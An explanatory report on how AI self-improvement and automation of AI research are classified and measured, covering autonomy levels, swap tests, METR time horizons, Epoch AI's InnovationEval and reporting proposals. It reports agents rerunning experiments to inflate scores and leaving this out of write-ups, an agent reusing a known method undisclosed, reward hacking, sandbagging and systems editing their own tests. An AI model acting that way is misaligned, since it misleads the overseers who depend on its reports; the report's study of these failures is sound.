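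1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed. Engineers decide to train the model on more worked algebra, and the AI writes the code and runs the training.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them. It finds that the model fails at geometry and decides to add diagrams to the training data.
3. AI decides what experience it needs next. It writes its own practice problems and picks which ones to attempt.
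4. AI turns feedback from its use in the world into lasting changes. When users keep correcting the same mistake, it updates itself so that the mistake doesn't come back.
5. AI can redesign the improvement process itself. It changes how it searches for weaknesses and compares fixes, and its successors use the new procedure.

According to 爱范儿, recursion begins when an AI improves the research method and passes the better method on, and an AI that only checks its own answers isn't on the path to recursion.

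The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. They put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, 18.7% at Levels 3 and 4, and 5.9% (about 29 papers) at Level 5. A small coding agent that rewrites its own instructions for proposing changes could qualify for Level 5, so a paper at that level doesn't necessarily describe a powerful system. The Rundown AI points out that the figures only classify research, and that nobody has yet worked out how to sustain gains over successive generations of models. The researchers consider coding the clearest route to self-improvement because feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive.

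Even at Level 5, the roadmap allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, decide what resources the AI gets and veto releases. A Level 5 system could therefore fall well short of Clark's end point, AI research with no human involvement. It might not even meet Cotra's adequacy milestone, because an AI that can redesign its research process may still achieve nothing unless people give it goals.

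An AI also needn't gain these kinds of control in the order of the levels. For example, a laboratory could let an AI rewrite its own research procedure (Level 5) without ever letting it learn from users (Level 4).

### Anthropic's continuum

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a similar handover within one company. Its periods run from unaided human work to "Closing the loop" and have no sharp boundaries. The essay compares the handover to a career. New employees carry out tasks that someone else specified, such as fixing a broken button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and choose the method themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. In engineering, Claude had reached the middle stage, where people still supplied the goal but no longer had to supply the method.

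The company's experiment in AI safety research shows how far the handover of research to AI had gone. A team of agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment would probably count as Level 2 or 3 on the September roadmap, since the agents chose their own strategies but didn't change how later agents do research.

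Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make some of the judgements its researchers make. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. A company that let the models overrule its researchers would therefore have lost many good decisions as well as bad ones.

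AI can also gain control without anyone deciding that it should. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company added an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It makes the process safer as an extra check, but if busy engineers start approving whatever it passes, AI will control both the writing and the checking. That would increase loop closure, the degree to which a cycle of proposing, testing and adopting improvements runs without people, even with no change in official policy.

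In a June essay, Anthropic said it was probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the research while people set directions and judge results. It also described a future in which AI builds its own successors and people shift most of their effort to oversight and verification. A reader could place a company between these two futures, but the essay doesn't specify which decision AI would have to take over from people for the self-improvement loop to count as closed.

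### What "Level 3" means

Numbered levels look more precise than a continuum, but the numbers don't carry over from one scheme to another.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Software at the lowest level changes its own code without necessarily getting better. At the middle level it improves its performance within a fixed design. At the highest level, recursive self-improvement, it can repeatedly replace its own methods, and each version is better at producing the next.

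Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision in the Era of Agents*, a November survey of agents that work with images, use levels from 0 to 3. A Level 0 agent follows a fixed plan, and a Level 1 agent can revise its plan during a task. A Level 2 agent keeps what it learns for later tasks, but the procedure that turns experience into improvements, called the updater, stays the same. If *A*ₖ is the agent after *k* rounds of improvement, *E*ₖ is its experience so far and *U*₀ is the updater, then

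*A*ₖ₊₁ = *U*₀(*A*ₖ, *E*ₖ).

At Level 3, the agent also uses experience to revise the updater itself, from *U*ₖ to *U*ₖ₊₁, and the revised updater makes the next round of changes.

| Scheme | Range | What the third level means |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2015 | 1–3 | AI repeatedly replaces its own methods and gets better at doing so |
| *The Last AI Built by Humans*, September 2026 | 1–5 | AI decides what experience it needs next |
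| *Vision in the Era of Agents*, November 2026 | 0–3 | AI revises its updater and uses the revised version |

Level 3 is the highest level on two of these scales and the middle level on the third. An AI that revises its own updater would be at Level 3 in the vision survey but Level 5 in the roadmap.

One real system shows the mismatch in reverse. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an AI that writes a package of reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, tests it and rewrites it based on the results. According to the paper, the AI carries out improvements, chooses strategies and acquires experience, which are the kinds of control that define the roadmap's first three levels. The AI's weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosing faults never change, so the vision survey's definitions would put it at Level 2. The paper still calls the process recursive self-improvement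 because each version of the package builds on the last. *Vision in the Era of Agents* places several other methods described as recursive self-improvement at Level 2.

A company that announces "Level 3 self-improvement" could mean that its AI picks its own practice problems or that the AI rewrites its own learning procedure, depending on the scheme. Carmakers avoid this problem because they mostly use one standard. A law or contract that refers to a level of self-improvement would have to name the scheme, and preferably the edition.

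A single number also hides differences between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine of the core contributors to an open mathematics and search model rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of development work on a five-level scale. They put experimentation and deployment at Level 4, where AI plans and iterates by itself within limits that people set, and the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at Level 2, where AI follows procedures that people specify. The average of those two ratings is Level 3, where AI manages routine work while people approve consequential decisions, but that describes neither kind of work.

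### Product claims and process claims

At the top level of all three schemes, AI changes the way it improves itself. An engineer can usually tell from a system's design whether it can do this, but whether the change makes the system better at improving itself is a separate question. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the September roadmap makes roughly this distinction between structural and effective recursion.

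The distinction predates current systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not only in its performance on tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, could rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Current systems rely instead on tests, which are much easier to pass by luck.

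Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how well published tests support claims about self-improving AI systems. They searched for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 90 studies that built a self-improving system, tested it and described it in those terms. They separated product claims, which are about how good the final system is, from process claims, which are about how the improvement procedure behaves.

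| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Studies that reported such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over several rounds | Independent tests at successive rounds | 27 of the 45 that claimed this (60%) |
| The procedure works repeatedly | Independent tests of two or more complete reruns | 20 of 90 (22%) |
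| The improvement procedure has got better | Earlier and later procedures compared from the same start, on the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claimed this (15%) |

The figures count the tests that studies reported, regardless of the results. They probably make the field look better than it is. An AI assistant did the first reading of each paper. When a person independently coded a random sample, a third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in that sample, only 45% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% tested two or more reruns. The census covers only posted papers, so it is not evidence about the loops that AI companies run privately.

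Even a simple product claim can be wrong if a system keeps whatever scores best. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which has any real effect, and accepts each one that beats the current best score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that, if the random errors in the scores are independent, the loop will accept about four changes on average. With normally distributed errors, the final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the system will appear to have gained 5 points without having improved at all. Retesting it on new tasks would show an average gain of zero.

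Testing on new tasks won't expose a false gain if the new grader shares the bias of the grader that guided the loop. For example, an AI judge may score long answers too highly. A system that learns to write longer answers will then get higher scores from that judge, and from a similar judge on new tasks. If length adds 6 undeserved points to the development score and the second judge has half the bias, the new test will overstate the gain by 3 points. In one study in the census, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

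Repeating the whole process guards against a different kind of luck, since a loop may happen to find a good change early in one run and never find it again. Of the studies, 73% reported only one run or didn't specify the number. Reruns are expensive, which probably explains much of this, but a company planning to rely on a self-improving system would want to know whether the system's first success was typical.

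A larger budget could also explain a gain. Only 37% of the studies compared their loop with a baseline on the same budget, such as making many attempts with the original system and keeping the best. A loop that does worse than this baseline may still have improved the system, but the same budget would have produced better results without self-improvement.

### The swap test

The most distinctively recursive claim is that the improvement procedure has itself got better. A rising score can't establish this because the system and the procedure change together, so an ordinary run never shows how well the new procedure would have improved the old system.

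In this invented example, a coding agent gains 3 points in its first round of self-improvement. Several rounds later, it gains 6 points in one round. Its improvement procedure may have become twice as good, or the agent may have picked up a tool along the way that makes further gains easier, in which case the original procedure would now also gain 6 points. The table gives both explanations.

| Starting system | Procedure | Gain if only the system got easier to improve | Gain if the procedure also got better |
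|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 | 3 |
| Latest | Latest | 6 | 6 |
| Original | Latest | 3 | 5 |
| Latest | Original | 6 | 4 |

An ordinary run produces only the top two rows, which are the same under both explanations, so more runs of the same kind wouldn't help.

A swap test fills in one of the other rows. The researchers make two copies of the original agent and improve one with the original procedure and the other with the latest, using the same computing budget for each. They then test both copies on tasks that neither procedure has used. If both copies gain 3, the procedure hasn't improved, but if the first gains 3 and the second gains 5, it has, at least from that starting point.

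The two starting agents have to be identical, not just equal in score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the example of two systems that both score zero, where any procedure would raise one by 0.1 and the other by 0.8. A researcher who tried the old procedure on one and the new procedure on the other could find a difference of 0.7 that had nothing to do with the procedures.

Self-improvement can also go undetected, because a system's gains shrink as it approaches the maximum score, even if its procedure is getting better. A swap test that starts from an earlier version, which still has room to improve, would reveal the better procedure.

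*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports one of the few proper swap tests. The researchers improved one copy of a released system with their original procedure and another copy with a version of the procedure that had revised itself. On the same budget, the original procedure added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. This is good evidence that the revised procedure is better, but not that improvements compound. Showing that would require repeating the test over several generations and finding that the advantage kept growing.

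Of the 26 studies that claimed a better procedure, 23 reported some kind of comparison, and the new procedure did better in 22 of them. Few of these comparisons were swap tests:

- Four started from identical systems on equal budgets. The later procedure won in three, and the remaining result was mixed.
- Three started from identical systems but didn't state that the budgets were equal.
- Seven compared a full run in which the procedure could change with one in which it couldn't. This shows whether letting it change was worthwhile, but the two runs soon produce different systems, so it doesn't show that the later procedure is better from any given start.
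- Nine made other comparisons, such as with an entirely different method.

A better final product is still valuable, and a study that claims nothing more doesn't need a swap test. The test matters when someone uses that improvement to forecast further gains, because an agent that gained 20 points with a fixed procedure may be near its limit, while one that gained as much and also improved its procedure might go much further.

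An AI company could run a version of this test on its own research. It could give its old and new research agents the same partly trained model, the same computing budget and a month, then compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar trial that includes people, in which a random half of a company's teams get the new model. Including people makes the trial more realistic but much harder to keep fair.

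### The case for ranking by control

Levels of control are a good guide to where a system needs oversight, though they are poor evidence of how fast it will improve. Each decision people hand over removes a point at which someone might have noticed a problem. If a company's AI selects its own training data, someone needs to check the data, and if it edits its own tests, the company needs other tests that the AI can't change. In the census, 14 of the 90 systems changed their own evaluator, scoring rules or tests, and eight of those had no fixed outside reference governing the changes. An ordinary benchmark score wouldn't reveal this, and a system's scores on its own tests could rise because the tests had become easier.

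People can also withhold control from a capable system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several autonomy scales, reports the argument that designers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. A rule about control can therefore limit how a company uses a capable model, while a capability threshold takes effect only once a model has the capability.

A July proposal on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), attaches duties to five tiers of control.

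| Tier | What AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limit its resources and submit to outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Get a special licence and accept continuous audits |
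| 5 | Runs the full recursive loop | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

The proposal would also split up the loop so that no single system could propose, evaluate and deploy the same change, and people would have to approve every major change. According to the proposal, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, which start from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe, don't break the loop down this way.

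Human control needn't slow research much if people keep control of the right decisions. *MetaRSI / RSI2* describes three components that process thousands of records and candidate changes, and four agents that make relatively few decisions in each cycle. A person doing the high-volume work would slow the whole process and add little judgement. A person who made the scheduling agent's decisions could steer the process while the rest ran automatically, and the paper predicts that the first use in a new field will look like this. It also treats human involvement as a temporary stage on the way to full autonomy, so its reason for keeping people involved is that they currently make better decisions. Safety might require keeping them involved for longer.

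The main weakness of these schemes is that they don't measure a system's capability or speed. A toy program that rewrites its own learning rule could be at Level 5, while a frontier model doing enormous amounts of work following human designs would be at Level 1. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which sets out six levels of autonomy in science, warns that the levels don't by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. Like Clark's single end point, a level of control could miss an acceleration such as Anthropic's. A rule based on control would need a minimum capability threshold, or it would burden university researchers running small experiments.

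A level can also overstate how much control people have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any description of autonomous self-improvement must specify how much humans are involved and where. For example, a reviewer with a veto who has eight hours to approve 240 changes has an average of two minutes for each. The reviewer may also have to rely on the AI's account of what it changed, which can be misleading. The company could still say that a person approves every change.

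A company could measure how effective such a veto is by planting flawed changes among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers reject. If they caught 18 of 20, people would still have real control over that decision, but if they caught only two, the AI would in practice be making it, and the company should rate the system as one that does.

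## Tests and task lists: what AI can be seen to do

Levels of control don't show how much an AI could do if people let it do more, which a company would want to know before handing over another decision. The direct way to find out is to give AI the work and see how far it gets. METR does this with a large set of tidy, self-contained tasks, and the research institute Epoch AI has done it with one realistic research project. Epoch AI has also listed the tasks that make up AI research, which helps show what the tests leave out.

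### How METR measures a time horizon

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a computer can score. A long task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, since each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

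METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they start without context on the task, as a new hire or a freelancer would. An employee who already knew the code would be faster, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may save that employee much less than two hours.

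The AI makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the AI's time horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the AI's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Suppose *h* is four hours and *k* is 1. The AI then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short. But a company that wanted to stop checking an AI's work would care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

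The horizon measures task difficulty, though people sometimes take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continued, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a month of full-time work in under ten months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

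The report's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that models could already complete nearly all of METR's older tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Suppose a test has 31 eight-hour tasks and *k* is again 1. On the curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would pass about 24 of them, and a model with a 54-hour horizon would pass about 27. Passing three more tasks by luck could therefore make a model's horizon look twice as long as it is.

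Longer tasks would separate the two models, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

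*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do.

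The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR expanded its task set in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new set was better, but nobody can say which set of software tasks is right for judging progress towards automated research.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A forecaster who extends the trend has to guess how hard the next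 few doublings will be, and METR has the fewest tasks in that range.

The result also depends on how testers set up the model. METR gives each model a scaffold, software that provides tools and manages the model's steps. It adjusts the scaffold on practice tasks before the test. When METR moved to a new testing platform and repeated the same tasks, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and its estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the old scaffold suited those two models slightly better. The effect was small next to the other uncertainties, but a test with a poor scaffold would understate what a company could get from its own model.

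Time-horizon estimates also depend on which successes are counted. METR searches its runs for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, and people review the suspicious ones. In June, METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and handled suspect runs. According to the trade publication R&D World, discarding them removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of its figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, so it almost certainly relied on other evidence too.

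A model that hides its ability would score below its true ability. METR can recheck a success that looks too good, but a deliberate failure looks much like a real one. This will probably become a bigger problem as models get better at recognising tests.

### From checkable tasks to research

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best on tasks where a computer can check each attempt, and most tests use the same kind of task.

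AI progress could look more general than it is. Epoch AI studied several measures of AI ability and found that progress had accelerated on three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a test of unusual machine learning problems that gives models no outside tools, although the earlier data were too sparse to rule it out.

METR's November report included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap could narrow. But designing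 good tests is part of AI research, so a company whose AI can't do it still needs people for that work.

Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a large gap is still believable, because OpenAI's published success rates are also well below those implied by METR's horizons.

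The best evidence on the other side concerns research taste, which many people expected AI to learn last. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores part of it. A model receives a research problem, designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. The score is how much computing power the model needs to match the best human expert on that problem. Across eight problems and 24 experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

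This matters for forecasts such as *AI 2027*, in which most of the acceleration comes from AI choosing better experiments. But the trend depends on the measure. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Models' final scores on the same problems have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. One possible reason for the difference is that an expert's score rises quickly at first and then flattens. A model that ends up only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score long before its own run ended, so a small gain in score can mean a large saving in computing power.

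Sherburn also gave every model its problem in advance, so none had to choose a problem worth a month of work. That choice is the part of research taste that nobody has yet managed to score.

### InnovationEval: inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval covers more of the research process. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first use, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one introduced in a recent paper. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

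The agents ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the paper. Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor) and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. It had to think of an idea, implement it, run experiments, analyse the results and try again until it succeeded or gave up.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's brought a small one, 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But Sol's method also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times, its gain fell to 15% of SDPO's. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

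Both agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the agents got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. This is the same error as accepting the luckiest of 99 useless changes, and the agents' reasoning showed that both recognised it would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail new mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

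Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, somebody had to check every result. If checking an agent's research takes a skilled person nearly as long as doing it themselves, the agent saves little labour however much it produces.

Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It searched its starting code for "SDPO" but didn't say in its write-up that it was using an existing method. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. Fable 5 failed to match the paper even when Epoch AI gave it the full text.

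These failures are more surprising than the first ones, since Owen's interviewees had considered coding one of the easier steps to automate. Here, even agents that already had the idea couldn't get its full benefit, so a lack of original ideas wasn't the only obstacle.

This test is limited evidence because it covers a single paper and companies have since replaced both models that took the original version. It also sets a high bar. Most research ideas fail, but SDPO worked well enough to publish, and the test compares the models' results with the paper's rather than with those of a human team given the same task and budget. A good researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

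MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a "shadow evaluation" in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The original researchers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed the engineering without help but had made no substantial progress on the questions. Among other things, they misjudged what was good enough to publish, handled dead ends badly and drifted from their instructions. The researchers may have favoured their own approach, but with scores this low, that probably made little difference.

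Neither method is easy to repeat. Once new models have trained on a paper, it can no longer serve as a test of invention, so Epoch AI will need a new paper for each generation of models. Unpublished papers avoid this problem for a few months, but somebody has to persuade researchers to share them.

### A list of more than 60 tasks

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at the public list of research tasks that Steve Newman had found missing. Epoch AI worried that forecasters extend the trends that are easiest to measure without knowing what those trends leave out.

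The list is modeled on a US government database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Economists use the database to estimate how much of each job AI could do, but it is too vague for AI research. Its closest occupation, computer and information research scientist, has 15 tasks, and almost any programmer does the first, which is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

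Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category covers watching training runs and fixing problems as they arise, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It took particular care with tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to use a new training recipe on a larger scale, because people disagree most about those.

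Each task has a rating for how much current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps now and then, without changing how people do the work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while people do most of it and review everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while people supervise and approve |
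| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The scale mostly measures autonomy, since a higher rating means people are less involved. It doesn't measure how good the work is. The ratings are Epoch AI's own impressions, which it calls quite subjective. They would be more convincing if company researchers rated their own tasks, or if each rating came with a test result.

Even so, the list shows differences that a single stage label hides. One company at "Level 3" might have AI do large parts of every task, while another has AI write all the code alone and people choose every experiment. Better coding agents would help the first company but do almost nothing for the second, which needs better research taste. The companies also face different risks, since the first has people close to every task and the second may be running code that nobody reads.

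A list also makes it easier to see which tasks a test covers. METR's horizon provides a lot of evidence about how well AI writes and debugs code, but very little about how well it runs five projects at once. Epoch AI suggests that companies could use the list to ask staff how much AI helps with each task, or to sort records of AI use, as OpenAI did in September.

Any single number that summarizes the list, such as the share of tasks that AI can do alone, depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose AI can do 30 of 60 tasks, or 50%. If somebody splits ten of those 30 into three smaller tasks each, AI can do 50 of 80, or 63%, although the AI has not changed. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would fix this, but those hours change as AI takes over some of the work.

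Epoch AI raises the further problem that full automation might not require every task on the list. For example, people write memos to share what they have learned, but AI systems may not need to. Future AI might also improve through methods that look nothing like today's research, and a list of human tasks would not capture that change.

### Why test anyway

Test scores have too many weaknesses to establish that AI has reached a stage such as "automated researcher", but the alternatives are often slower. METR (2026) noted in July that progress in finished models lags behind automation. The public record of discoveries can lag too. In August, METR (2026) looked at seven long-running optimisation problems, including file compression and the chess program Stockfish, and found no clear acceleration. Less than three months later, it published its estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic. The two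 findings concern different things, but anyone waiting for public discoveries to speed up would have been late to notice the change at Anthropic.

Tests have also been a better guide than some experts' impressions. In 2025, Ege Erdil said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. At the time, models already beat people for the first two hours of METR's RE-Bench research tasks, then fell behind. Charles Foster of METR called the benchmark "an early warning sign" because it was much easier than real research. Within about a year, agents were doing much longer software tasks.

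Cotra's experience is similar. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she didn't take the estimate literally, but it was enough to show that her forecast was probably too low. By November, public models had reached 27 hours, though on different tasks.

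Failed tests are usually more informative than passed ones for judging which stage AI has reached. If a model makes a proper attempt at tidy, well-specified research tasks and fails, it almost certainly can't do the whole job. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, as Anthropic found with its entry-level threshold. A capability threshold therefore needs at least one test that current models clearly fail. METR's older software tasks no longer serve this purpose well, but InnovationEval and the shadow evaluation still could, if someone keeps repeating them on new models with new papers.

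Outsiders can also run many of these tests, at least on public models. Anyone can inspect the data behind METR's time horizons, up to January's version, and disagree with the analysis, as ErnestScribbler did. By contrast, METR's review of Anthropic's pace relied on evidence that the company mostly redacted. Access to unreleased models or to a model's raw reasoning also comes with conditions. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

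Tests can also measure how much AI helps people do research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design resembles the trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose for companies. The study was a small pilot, and its task was again one that a computer could score. If participants had to choose the research question, the results would be much harder to grade, but the study would test the step that neither InnovationEval nor TasteVal left to the agents.

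## Reporting metrics and proposals for governments

Capability tests can show that a model is able to do a research task, but a government would also want to know how much research AI is doing, how fast the companies are progressing and whether anyone is checking the work. Mostly only the companies have this information, so policy proposals usually begin with reporting. Under several proposals, companies would report figures that change gradually, such as the share of research spending that goes on computing power, rather than declare that they have reached a named stage.

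### What the Georgetown workshop could agree on

The July 2025 workshop at Georgetown shows why people find it hard to agree on stages. Its participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology". Toner and colleagues report that people with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people and those who expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some key areas.

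Each group could fit the other's evidence into its own view. In 2025, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One group could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other could blame the software that connects a model to a computer and expect a quick fix. Successes were also ambiguous. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, that might help it automate the rest, or AI might only have started with the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

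Calling a stage "near-full automation" favors one side of this dispute, because the name implies that little is left to do. Both groups could accept a figure for the number of hours researchers spend writing code, even if they still disagreed about what it means. The participants agreed that gathering such figures would be very valuable. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare now.

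One danger is that governments could be taken by surprise, because research could speed up enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside it. The amount of warning governments would get depends partly on how easily those systems learn other work. There would be a gap between automated research and large effects elsewhere if the systems needed a lot of new data or slow trial and error in every new field, but there might be hardly any gap if they could learn from a few examples.

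Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially valuable and feasible to collect: how long a task AI can complete, how fast AI research is progressing, and what researchers inside AI companies think. They also wanted data on the size and sophistication of the tasks companies hand to AI, but didn't mark it as especially feasible to collect.

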